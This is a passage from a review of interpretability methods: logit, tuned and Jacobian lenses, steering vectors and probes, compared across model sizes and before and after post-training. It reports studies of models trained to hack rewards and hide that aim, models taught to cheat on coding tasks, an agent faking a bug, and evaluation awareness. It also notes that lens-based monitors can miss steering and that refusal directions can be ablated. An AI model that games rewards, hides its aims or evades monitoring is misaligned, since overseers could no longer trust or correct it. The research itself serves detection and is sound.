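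A steering experiment provides some evidence that these readings reflect something the models use. Schut and colleagues steered models towards topics such as animals while the models wrote in languages other than English. Vectors computed from English sentences worked better than vectors computed from sentences in the output language. This is consistent with the models choosing topic words in a space close to English, although English vectors might also work better because the models learned English best.

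### Frequent words in the early layers

The tuned lens gives different readings of the early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied it to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* At Pythia's first layer, the top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced about 80% of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that models start with statistical guesses and refine them as they incorporate more context.

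The same readings appear in all four models, but the apparent guessing may come from the tuned lens rather than the models. When an activation carries little information about the next word, the lens minimizes its training error by showing common words, whether or not the model is predicting them. With the logit lens, Wendler and colleagues instead found a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary in the early layers of Llama-2-7B. Gupta and colleagues report checks that the tuned lens reflects the information in early layers, but those layers could hold little information without the model guessing common words.

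Gupta and colleagues' results on multiple-choice questions are stronger because they also tested them without the lens. In the first half of the network, the valid answers (A, B, C and D) rose to the top of the tuned lens readings, and in the second half the model settled on one of them. The researchers then took an activation from a prompt about the sentiment of a text and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered an A-to-D question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The switch occurred at about the layer where the tuned lens had shown the transition. All four models behaved similarly, though none has more than 8 billion parameters.

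### How models of different depth use their layers

A larger model usually has more layers. The extra layers could add new steps to the computation, or the same steps could be spread over more layers. A small model's middle layer would be a good guide to a large model's middle layer only in the second case.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, mostly on school mathematics problems. In Llama-3.1-70B, the logit lens reading began to approach the final output around the middle of the network. They then skipped layers one at a time. Skipping one in the second half changed the prediction of the current token but had almost no effect on predictions for later tokens. They infer that the second half mostly refines the current token's prediction and does not compute results for later use.

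The layer-skipping results were similar in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and in the instruction-tuned 70B model. The pattern was weaker in Qwen3. In Qwen3-32B, the early layers hardly used what other early layers had computed at earlier tokens, and the model combined most of that information around layer 40. The 8B and 14B versions did not show this, so a pattern found in two sizes of a family may not hold in a third.

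Csordás and colleagues also tested directly whether layers match by relative depth. They fitted a linear map from every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) to every layer of Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers). Layers at the same relative depth predicted each other best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. The test covered only one pair of models from one family, and a map fitted to whole activations is weak evidence about any particular behaviour. The best relative depth for refusal, for instance, varied widely among Arditi and colleagues' models. Relative depth is a sensible place to start searching a larger model, but researchers still need to test other layers.

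In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) used three markers to measure where refinement begins in Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The first is the point where layers stop partly cancelling what is already in the residual stream and start reinforcing it. The other two use the logit lens. One is the layer where the lens reading's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and the other is the layer where the reading's top five words first overlap with the final top five by more than 30%. The table gives the relative depth of each marker for the instruction-tuned models on school mathematics.

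| Model | Layers | Reinforcing begins | Lens divergence halves | Lens top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The first marker changes little with model size. Hu and colleagues describe a mild upward trend in the lens markers, but on these problems nearly all of the increase occurs between the models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Those two models have the same number of layers, so extra depth can't explain it. The markers didn't change much on harder problems either.

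The late lens readings may mean that the models settle on a word only in the last tenth of the network, or that they settle earlier in coordinates the logit lens can't read. A tuned lens could have helped to separate these explanations, but Hu and colleagues didn't use one. They also acknowledge that the lens markers are unstable. For a 1.5B model trained to reason, the divergence marker fell at a relative depth of 0.07 on school mathematics, but at 0.75 and 0.89 on two other sets of questions.

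### Vectors that steer but don't appear in the lens

Billa found that the logit lens predicts where steering towards a single word will work. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, similarly expected that steering a model to do a whole task would fail wherever the lens could not read the answer. Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals and capital cities, on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Nadaf calls the steering vectors function vectors, but they are differences in means, calculated by subtracting the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them.

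Steering counted as a success if the steered model answered more than 10% of questions correctly. The lens counted as a success if, at its best layer, its top ten tokens included the correct one for more than 10% of unsteered prompts. The table counts the 72 combinations of task and model.

| | Vector steers | Vector does not steer |
|---|---|---|
| Lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Lens does not read the answer | 10 | 1 |

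Steering worked in 95% of the cases where the lens could read the answer and in 91% of those where it couldn't, so at these thresholds the lens reading barely predicted whether steering would work. In the three cases in the top right corner, all from Mistral, steering was less accurate than the lens, which contradicts the paper's claim that steering accuracy always matches or exceeds lens accuracy.

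The most striking gap was for capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%. The 5.6% came from layer 32, the last layer, where the logit lens gives the model's own next-token prediction, so the unsteered model itself hardly ever ranked the expected token in its top ten.

Steering was also scored differently from the lens, since it got credit if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five tokens. When Nadaf applied the lens to the steered activations, it still reached at most 7.8%. If those readings include the last layer, the steered model must usually have started its answer with some other token. Part of the gap between steering and the lens may come from the scoring rather than from a representation hidden from the lens.

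Nadaf tried two stronger methods for reading activations. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps, although the table lists ten. This lens could rescale and shift each number in the activation but could not combine them. It would have failed on the rotating toy model described earlier, so the result is weak evidence about a full tuned lens.

The other reader was a small neural network trained to predict the answers, and it found them in five of the ten cases. Nadaf trained a second network on shuffled answers as a control. For the colours of objects, the real network's top ten included the right answer 82% to 88% of the time, but the control did at least as well because there are so few colours to choose from.

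The vectors themselves also looked meaningless when Nadaf decoded them with the logit lens, and even those that steered with over 90% accuracy produced unrelated word fragments. They often worked best in the first quarter of the network, while answers became readable only near the end. A vector that triggers a task doesn't have to resemble any particular answer. Billa's vectors for factual concepts, by contrast, targeted specific words and worked best late in the network, where a useful vector is more likely to resemble the target word.

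Gibberish from the logit lens is therefore not a good reason to discard a steering vector, and a monitor that relies on the lens cannot rule out that someone is steering the model. The effect of steering on the lens readings also depends on the model family. In the instruction-tuned Mistral, adding the vector for object colours raised the share of readable answers from 1.2% to 91.8%, whereas in Llama and Gemma steering left the readings almost unchanged on the tasks where the lens had failed. All six models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Nadaf thinks larger models may represent answers in a form closer to their output vocabulary, which would narrow the gap, but did not test any.

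### One probe from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters

Few studies apply the same reading method to both sub-billion and mid-size models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) does so for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It covers 15 instruction-tuned models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

At every layer, the researchers computed a probe as the difference-in-means direction between prompts that suggest a test and prompts that suggest ordinary use. They then projected the activations from 400 prompts in another dataset onto the direction and measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of prompt. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random prompt that suggests a test scores higher than a random one that suggests ordinary use, so 0.5 is chance. For each model, they report the layer whose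 AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.

This distance grew with model size, and the paper describes the growth as a power law:

distance = a × N^k

where N is the number of parameters. The text gives no value for the exponent k, which makes the law hard to use for forecasting, although forecasting is one of the paper's stated aims. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so a rising power law must break down at some size.

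The choice of models is a bigger problem. The researchers left the Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, out of the main analysis. They cite unusual layer patterns and reports that Qwen had seen benchmark data during training, but their appendix shows that Qwen's scores also did not rise with size. They name only ten other models: five Gemma 3, two Llama 3.1, two Phi-3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, and its 27B model is an outlier whose best layer is the third. It would be fairer to say that the signal grew with size in a few families but not in Qwen.

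Choosing the best layer on the same prompts used for scoring also favours large models slightly, since an 80-layer model has more chances of a high score than a shallow one. The prompt format also affects the score. GPT-OSS-20B scored much higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives.

Even a solid trend would show only what a probe can separate. It would not predict the model's output or show that the model uses the information the probe reads. Test questions and everyday requests differ in wording and topic, and larger models may just represent those differences more clearly. The study did not add or ablate the direction to test whether it affects behaviour. Its main analysis includes only one model with under a billion parameters, the 270-million-parameter Gemma. The other one it tested, Qwen2.5-0.5B, belongs to the family that did not fit the trend.

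## The Jacobian lens from Claude down to GPT-2

Researchers made most of the findings so far in small models and then tested them in larger ones, but the Jacobian lens started in a large model. Anthropic developed it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a production model, and repeated the key tests on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Outside researchers have since tried it on open models as small as the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so comparing Claude models can show that something changes with size, but not at what size.

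### Finding the unspoken step

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-lens, logit lens and tuned lens on six sets of prompts. To answer each prompt, the model has to work out a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the answer. In one two-step question, the answer is "red" and the unstated concept is "Mars". The other sets cover word associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets and typing errors.

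Anthropic's researchers knew the missing concept in advance for every prompt, and they chose only single-token concepts. They applied each lens at one position and counted a success if the concept was among the top k words at any layer. They combined the results for a range of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and associations but large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read the activations at a full stop or a line break, where the next token has little to do with the hidden concept. The tuned lens is trained to predict the output, so nothing in its training would make it show the concept there.

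On the Mars question, the J-lens showed "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but only word fragments below a relative depth of 0.58. The tuned lens showed "red" from 0.38 onwards.

The choice of lens can matter in practice. Anthropic tested a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this aim. At the start of its responses, even to unrelated questions, the J-lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias", while the logit lens showed neither word at the same positions.

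These comparisons also extend some small-model results to a frontier model. In Sonnet 4.5, as in the older open models that Belrose and colleagues studied, the tuned lens was the best predictor of the final output at every layer. The logit lens worked only in the later layers, but Anthropic's researchers call it very useful in practice. When Sonnet was asked for the Chinese antonym of "small", the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". Wendler and colleagues had found English in the middle layers of Llama 2, but they had only observed it without changing it. The Claude experiment shows that the model used the English to produce its answer, at least in this example.

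### Testing whether the model uses the step

A lens might display a concept that plays no part in the model's answer. To check for this, Anthropic's researchers exchanged one concept for another inside the activation. Let v_s be the J-lens direction for the true intermediate concept and v_t the direction for a substitute. Any activation can be written as some amount of each direction plus a remainder at right angles to both:

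h = a v_s + b v_t + remainder

The swap exchanges the two amounts and leaves the remainder alone:

h' = b v_s + a v_t + remainder

Suppose the stream is three numbers wide, the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and the direction for "ant" is (1, 1, 0). The activation (4, 1, 5) consists of 3 parts spider, 1 part ant and a remainder of (0, 0, 5). After the swap it has 1 part spider and 3 parts ant, which makes (4, 3, 5). When the researchers made this kind of swap at every token position in the question about the animal that spins webs, Sonnet's answer changed from 8 legs to 6.

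They repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, choosing each substitute at random from the same category as the true concept. A swap succeeded if the answer implied by the substitute became the model's top prediction. The success rate was 54% for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both larger models. In all three models, swaps along J-lens directions worked substantially more often than swaps along logit lens or tuned lens directions. Ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions.

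The ablation result partly follows from the method, because a J-lens direction is by definition one that tends to affect the output. The swaps are better evidence, because the direction for "ant" comes from what makes the model say "ant", and nothing in its construction involves the number 6.

In Sonnet, swapping the concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the spider direction contained a trace of "eight", and the concept swap simply exchanged one answer for another, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

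In another experiment, the researchers built the concept directions without the J-lens. For each intermediate concept, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracted the average for all the concepts. They then split each direction into a part that 25 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers kept the J-lens part fixed in later layers. The lens therefore captures only a small part of what the model represents about a concept, but the model depends mainly on that part for this kind of reasoning.

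Swaps don't work this well for every concept, even in Sonnet. In a test of 16 simple relations, such as a country's capital or continent, swaps succeeded on 42 of 48 trials with countries and on none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them may not line up with the directions for the number tokens. A failure with numbers in a smaller model would therefore be weak evidence that size is the problem.

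The researchers also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this test, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from near perfect to near zero. Performance on multiple-choice exams, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Claude Haiku. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude Sonnet could write out its working.

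This matters for repeating the work on a small model, because the standard tests for small models are often multiple-choice or classification tasks. Sonnet depended least on its J-lens directions in those tasks.

### The workspace layers

In Sonnet, the J-lens gives useful readings between relative depths of about 0.38 and 0.92. It shows mostly noise before this range and the next token after it. The table summarizes what each lens shows by depth.

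| Relative depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | Noise | Noise | Mostly its own constant term |
| 0.38 to 0.58 | Intermediate concepts begin to appear | Mostly noise | The eventual output |
| 0.62 to 0.92 | Intermediate concepts | Intermediate concepts, less reliably | The eventual output |
| Last few layers | The next token | The next token | The next token |

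The entry for the tuned lens in the early layers bears on Gupta and colleagues' claim that models begin with statistical guesses at common words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the tuned lens's matrix does almost nothing in the first third of Sonnet's layers. Nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens there comes from the constant vector b, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens's apparent guesses at those layers therefore mostly reflect the lens rather than the model. Gupta and colleagues studied four much smaller models, but the same check would be easy to run on them.

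Several measurements give the same boundaries for the workspace layers. One, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares how the J-lens directions are arranged at different layers. Two layers score high if they arrange the words alike, for example if "dog" and "puppy" have similar directions in both. By this measure, Sonnet's layers fall into an early block, a long middle block and a short final one. At the start of the middle block, the readings also become concentrated on a few words, and the same words start to persist from one token to the next.

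All of these measurements use the J-lens, so the early block might only mark the layers where the lens fails. A separate test avoids this problem. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and supplied a blend of two country names as the next token:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors the model normally receives for the two names. The researchers varied α and recorded where the activation lay on the line between the two pure cases. In early layers, it moved smoothly as α changed. From a relative depth of about 0.38 onward, it stayed near one country and then jumped to the other. The boundary is therefore at least partly a property of the model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had called for such a test after reading an early version of the work.

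Anthropic's researchers note that the middle block's boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only 25 layers made them look sharper than they are. Blurred boundaries in an open model therefore wouldn't contradict the Claude results.

### What changes from Haiku to Opus

The clearest trend with size comes from a test of whether a model can keep a concept active while doing something else. In one trial, the researchers told the models to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Sonnet's J-lens showed "orange" in the middle of the word "crookedly". In other trials, the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying, or track the length of each line while reading a passage. The target appeared more often in larger models, though the researchers say only that it "tends to increase with model size".

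It isn't clear how much of this trend reflects a growing ability to control what is active. In the fruit and arithmetic tasks, mentioning the target in the prompt was enough to make it appear in the J-lens on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it added little. Larger models may simply respond more to the mention. The better evidence of control is that, in every model tested, the target was much less present when the prompt said to ignore it as irrelevant than when the prompt only mentioned it. Forbidding the model to think about the target had hardly any effect. The precision of Opus 4.5 on the line-length task also depended heavily on the prompt's wording, ranging from 14% to 56%.

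The swap results give weaker support for a trend. With only 50 questions, the 16-point gap between Haiku (54%) and Sonnet (70%) could be chance, and the figure did not rise further in Opus.

Haiku differed more clearly in another experiment. When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, the models normally wrote about thoughts and feelings. Removing the strongest J-lens directions from the first third of the workspace layers made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 write mechanically and with detachment, but still fluently. Haiku became incoherent before its style changed. Perhaps fluent writing depends more on these directions in a smaller model, or the chosen layers suited Haiku less well.

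Three models from one company aren't enough to establish how the workspace depends on size. Anthropic's researchers say they do not know "how it scales with model size", and that smaller models might have an equally rich workspace, a smaller or less reliable one, or none.

### A mixed replication on an open model

Anthropic invited several outside experts to comment on the work. One of them, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His comments, which include a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

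Nanda's team reportedly used Qwen 3.6 27B and got mixed results. The multilingual and typing-error tests replicated, the two-step questions gave an ambiguous result, and the poetry and arithmetic tests did not replicate. The layers also divided less cleanly into blocks than in Claude. The team reportedly also briefly tried a 397-billion-parameter model.

If so, the lens can find unspoken concepts in a mid-size model, but less widely than in Sonnet. The lens may have failed to show planned rhymes because the model doesn't plan them, and intermediate sums because the model reaches the answer by another route. In Opus 4.5, by contrast, the steps are easy to follow. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21 at a relative depth of about 0.71, 42 at about 0.79 and 49 in the last few layers. Changing each number inside the model altered the answer at about the same depth where the lens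 had shown that number.

The other possibility is that the model represents the concept in a form that the lens can't read. A model's tokenizer determines which words have a J-lens direction. Anthropic found that the lens succeeded far less often when the hidden concept was a word of several tokens. For "photosynthesis", the best it could show was "phot". A prompt written for Claude may therefore fail on Qwen because Qwen's tokenizer splits the key word differently. Unless researchers check for this, the failure would look like an effect of model size.

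### Word directions in 23 open models

Murphy and Brostow (2026) made the broadest comparison by model size in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*. They computed J-lens directions for 23 base models from five families, ranging from a 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, to see whether different models arrange the same words in the same way. They did not look for unspoken concepts. Using base models is not a problem in itself, since Anthropic found the workspace in a base model too.

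For each model, they took the directions of 1,456 common words, subtracted the average direction, and recorded the cosine similarity of every pair of words s and t:

K[s, t] = cos(v_s − v_mean, v_t − v_mean)

The result is a table of which words have similar directions. Rotating the residual stream changes the numbers in the directions but not the angles between them, so two models' tables can be compared without a map between the models. Murphy and Brostow compared the tables using a version of CKA that gives 0 for unrelated tables and 1 for proportional ones.

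Models from different families scored 0.50 on average at the first layer and 0.78 near the end, at a relative depth of 0.87. With shuffled word labels, the score was 0.002. Within a family, agreement with other families' models rose by 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, though nearly all of the increase came below about one billion parameters. The Gemma 3 models scored lower than the rest, at 0.66 to 0.71, so family again mattered at least as much as size.

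Much of this agreement comes from the unembedding matrix rather than the middle of the network. The matrix's rows, which the logit lens uses uncorrected, scored 0.64. When Murphy and Brostow replaced the trained layers of ten models with random ones and kept only the trained unembedding, the score was still 0.57. But the trained layers also contribute something that the models share. After Murphy and Brostow removed the part that the unembedding could explain, the remaining agreement rose from 0.40 in early layers to 0.54 in late ones.

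This comparison covers only how the directions are arranged. A small model's directions could be arranged much like those in larger models even if the small model never uses them for its intermediate steps.

Murphy and Brostow also carried J-lens vectors from one model to another. They used 17 models with about 1 to 13 billion parameters and paired models of similar size from different families. They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. Steering towards a word has side effects, since a push towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburetor". They compared the carried vector's side effects on 2,499 other words with those of the target model's own vector. The rank correlation was 0.78 halfway through the network and 0.72 in late layers. An unrestricted linear map did somewhat better, at 0.85 and 0.78.

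This result adds a new kind of direction to those that others, including Armstrong and colleagues, have transferred. Maps fitted on the models' activations did slightly better, with correlations of 0.81 for a rotation and 0.89 for a linear map, so the result doesn't show that J-lens directions transfer better than ordinary ones. The models in each pair were also matched by size, so the experiment doesn't test whether a direction from a 1-billion-parameter model would work in a much larger one.

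Some of the carried vectors also worked on images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between two words' directions in a language model, such as "elephant" minus "dog", and added it to the visual input of Qwen3-VL, a model that describes pictures. It then often reported the new object. The success rate was 84% in the version with 2 billion parameters and 77% in those with 4 and 8 billion, so the larger versions were no easier to steer.

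### The J-lens loses on GPT-2

The J-lens seems to fail in the smallest models. An independent test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and GPT-2 medium (355 million) used 60 prompts to compare how highly the J-lens and the logit lens ranked the token the model went on to predict. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers of the small model and 22 of the 23 layers of the medium one. At the remaining layer they were effectively tied, with median ranks of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens.

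In the small model, the logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 in every layer, while the J-lens's was in the thousands in early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two. A programming error probably doesn't explain this gap. The code gave exactly the same output as the logit lens with the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, as it should, and the computed Jacobians matched the directly measured effects of small nudges.

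However, next-token prediction is the wrong test of the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-lens was also the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token in Sonnet 4.5, and was further from the model's output than even the logit lens through most of the network. But it was the best at finding unspoken concepts. The GPT-2 result therefore matches Anthropic's finding in a frontier model, and can't show that the J-lens stops working in small ones.

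The logit lens is also unusually hard to beat on GPT-2, and it did much worse on several other model families. If a model's coordinates hardly change from layer to layer, the J-lens has little to correct, and errors in its estimated correction can make the reading worse.

The estimate does seem to have been poor, but the small sample was probably not the main reason. The first version of the test used 30 text sequences, compared with Anthropic's 1,000, but increasing the number to 150 changed little. Anthropic also found that 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both other lenses on Sonnet. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) likewise found that one prompt was enough to show the broad division between early and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, and that 100 prompts gave nearly the same results as 1,000.

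Leaving out the start of each sequence made far more difference. On GPT-2, excluding the first 16 tokens from the average improved the J-lens's typical rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and excluding the first 32 improved it to 408. The unusually large activations of first tokens may have distorted the average. Anthropic tried a similar exclusion on Sonnet and saw no meaningful benefit, so a method chosen on a production model may need adjusting for a small one. Even the best version on GPT-2 remained far behind the logit lens.

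The ranking measure can easily give a good score to a lens that reads nothing from the activations. Keeping only the largest 1% of the numbers in the J-lens matrix appeared to reverse the result, with the J-lens scoring better at seven of 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts, this version produced only nine different top tokens, all common filler such as commas and spaces. It scored well because common tokens are often close to right.

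The test also covered tokens one to five places further on. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats at every distance, which means it gave those tokens thousands of times less probability. This result is harder to dismiss, because the J-lens averages an activation's effects on all later positions and so might be expected to predict later tokens well. Anthropic's finding doesn't explain it, because that concerned only next-token prediction.

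In GPT-2 medium, the gap was about 5 nats for the nearest of these tokens and about 7 for the others. It was smaller than in GPT-2 small at every distance. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these numbers don't support the idea that the J-lens falls further behind as models grow.

The future-token result is good evidence that the J-lens predicts upcoming text poorly in GPT-2. It is weaker evidence about unspoken concepts, because a concept can be active without appearing in the next few words, as "orange" was when Sonnet copied the sentence about the painting. Testing GPT-2 small for such concepts would require questions with a hidden step that it can answer reliably, and there may not be many. An instruction-tuned model with 0.5 to 2 billion parameters would be a better candidate, especially one on which the logit lens reads the middle layers badly.

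## The same model before and after post-training

GPT-2 and the 23 open models that Murphy and Brostow compared are base models, while the Claude models in Anthropic's main tests went through extensive post-training. A difference between the two groups could therefore come from post-training rather than size. The best way to separate these effects is to compare a base model with its own post-trained version, which has the same number of parameters and layers.

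### Assistant reactions in the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Anthropic researchers, compares a production model before and after post-training. It reports that the workspace already existed in the base model and that post-training mainly changed what appeared in it while the model read the user's message.

In one example, the user has taken a dose of Tylenol and writes that "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", the post-trained model's J-lens showed "safe" if the dose was 1,000 mg and "dangerous" if it was 8,000 mg. The base model's J-lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

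The researchers then tried three sets of prompts. In nine prompts, the user mentions a bereavement while asking about something practical. In ten, the user describes a hazard without noticing it, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. In seven, the user asks the model to think of an item and not reveal it yet. For the first two sets, the researchers chose words that would indicate a reaction, such as "sorry" and "grief". For the third, they used the item the model later named. They recorded the best J-lens rank of these words during the user's message and during the answer.

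Both models gave similar answers, and in both, the reaction words ranked at the top during the answer. In the post-trained model, they also tended to rank at or near the top during the user's message, which was much less common in the base model. Post-training may free those positions for preparing the answer, because an assistant doesn't have to predict the user's next words as a base model does. The sample is only 26 prompts and one pair of models, but the hidden-item prompts are fairly convincing because the researchers didn't choose the words.

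The researchers also looked for signs that the model monitors its own behaviour. They had the post-trained model play 40 characters and continue 12 conversations that had drifted away from Claude's usual manner. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the J-lens at the start of its turns, but never did in the base model on the same transcripts. In another test, the researchers started the model's answer with an option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. "BUT" then appeared strongly in the J-lens, but the model still argued for the imposed option in 88% of cases.

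The clearest numerical contrast comes from a version of the sentence-copying test in which both models were instructed not to think about a particular concept. In a control condition, they were instructed to think about it instead. The concepts were 30 famous names and 10 common nouns. In nearly every trial, the concept reached the J-lens's top five somewhere in the copied sentence, for both models and under both instructions.

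The table shows how often two other kinds of word reached the top five when the prompt said not to think about the concept.

| Word in the J-lens | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Any word beginning with "fail" | 17% | 93% |
| "damn" | 30% | 82% |

None of these words appeared in either model under the control instruction. With 40 concepts, chance can't explain gaps this large, but their meaning is less certain. Anthropic's researchers tentatively suggest that the model registers its failure to suppress the thought, but they caution that the instruction itself might produce the words. Suppression failed almost every time, so there were hardly any successful trials to compare against.

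Later fine-tuning can also change the readings. The researchers applied the J-lens to four training checkpoints of a model that other researchers had taught to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "fake" and "secretly" were almost absent from the baseline's readings. They appeared after fine-tuning on documents about such cheating, became stronger after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, and partly receded after safety training. A J-lens difference between two models could therefore come from one stage of fine-tuning.

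In Claude Haiku 4.5, the researchers linked a similar change to behaviour. They trained Haiku to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task to ask for one, then tested it without requesting any. The test used 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and now had to report its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the J-lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original Haiku's at 0.25. On a second honesty test, ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

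### Refusal in base models

DistilGPT-2 never refused requests, so no direction in it could be causing refusals, but more capable base models do refuse. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 blog post by Connor Kissane and colleagues, compares the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. The base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, and the chat models refused 90%.

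Kissane and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the base and chat versions of each model. Adding either direction to the base models made them refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablation removed nearly all of the base model's refusals. They conclude that chat training strengthens a mechanism these base models already have, including the one with half a billion parameters.

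In the LLaMA 1 base model, by contrast, addition worked but ablation failed. In Vicuna, its chat version, ablation worked only with Vicuna's own direction. Steering the base model with its own direction also often produced what the post calls "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims it doesn't understand the request or can't help.

Training data may explain the difference. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include its refusals, while LLaMA 1's text predates it. Commenters on the post also note that Qwen's developers included instruction data in the pretraining of the next generation, Qwen2. A modern "base model" may therefore have seen many examples of an assistant refusing requests. Pythia 12B, whose training data are public, refused only 13% of harmful requests. However, LLaMA 1 was also less capable than the newer models, and three pairs are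 too few to separate the effect of capability from that of training data.

### Directions that transfer one way

Du and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, from base models to post-trained ones. The table gives the refusal rates they measured for Llama-3.1-8B. The fine-tuned model was trained only to imitate example answers, while Instruct is Meta's fully post-trained version.

| Test | Target model | No steering | Own direction | Base model's direction |
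|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation, harmful requests | Base | 21% | 17% | n/a |
| | Fine-tuned | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| | Instruct | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| Addition, harmless requests | Base | 1% | 59% | n/a |
| | Fine-tuned | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| | Instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect in Instruct. Du and colleagues added it without adjusting its length, so a short vector might explain the weak result for addition, but not the result for ablation, because ablation depends only on the vector's direction. Du and colleagues also report limited transfer from base to chat in the same Qwen and Gemma pairs that Kissane and colleagues used.

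The two studies are compatible. Post-training may build a stronger refusal mechanism along a new direction without destroying the old one. If the new direction overlaps enough with the old one, it can still trigger refusals in the base model. Removing the old direction from the chat model would then leave most of the new mechanism intact. Neither study tested this explanation.

Adding the base direction made the fine-tuned model refuse 85% of the time, but Instruct only 8%. Another group trained the fine-tuned model separately from the same base model, so it is not an earlier stage of Instruct. The contrast therefore shows how differently two training recipes can affect the same base model.

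Post-training changed the representation of truth much less. Du and colleagues computed a direction from true and false statements and used it to flip the models' true-or-false judgments. In both post-trained models, the base model's direction had nearly the same effect as the model's own direction, differing by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete flip. Armstrong and colleagues similarly found that correctness directions transferred well between base and instruction-tuned models when the map included task prompts. A result about truthfulness in a base model is therefore a better guide to its post-trained version than a result about refusal.

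A direction can also have an effect only after post-training. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) computed a vector for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The vector came from the base model's activations but caused backtracking only in the version trained to reason, so testing it only in the base model would have missed the effect.

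### How the kind of safety training matters

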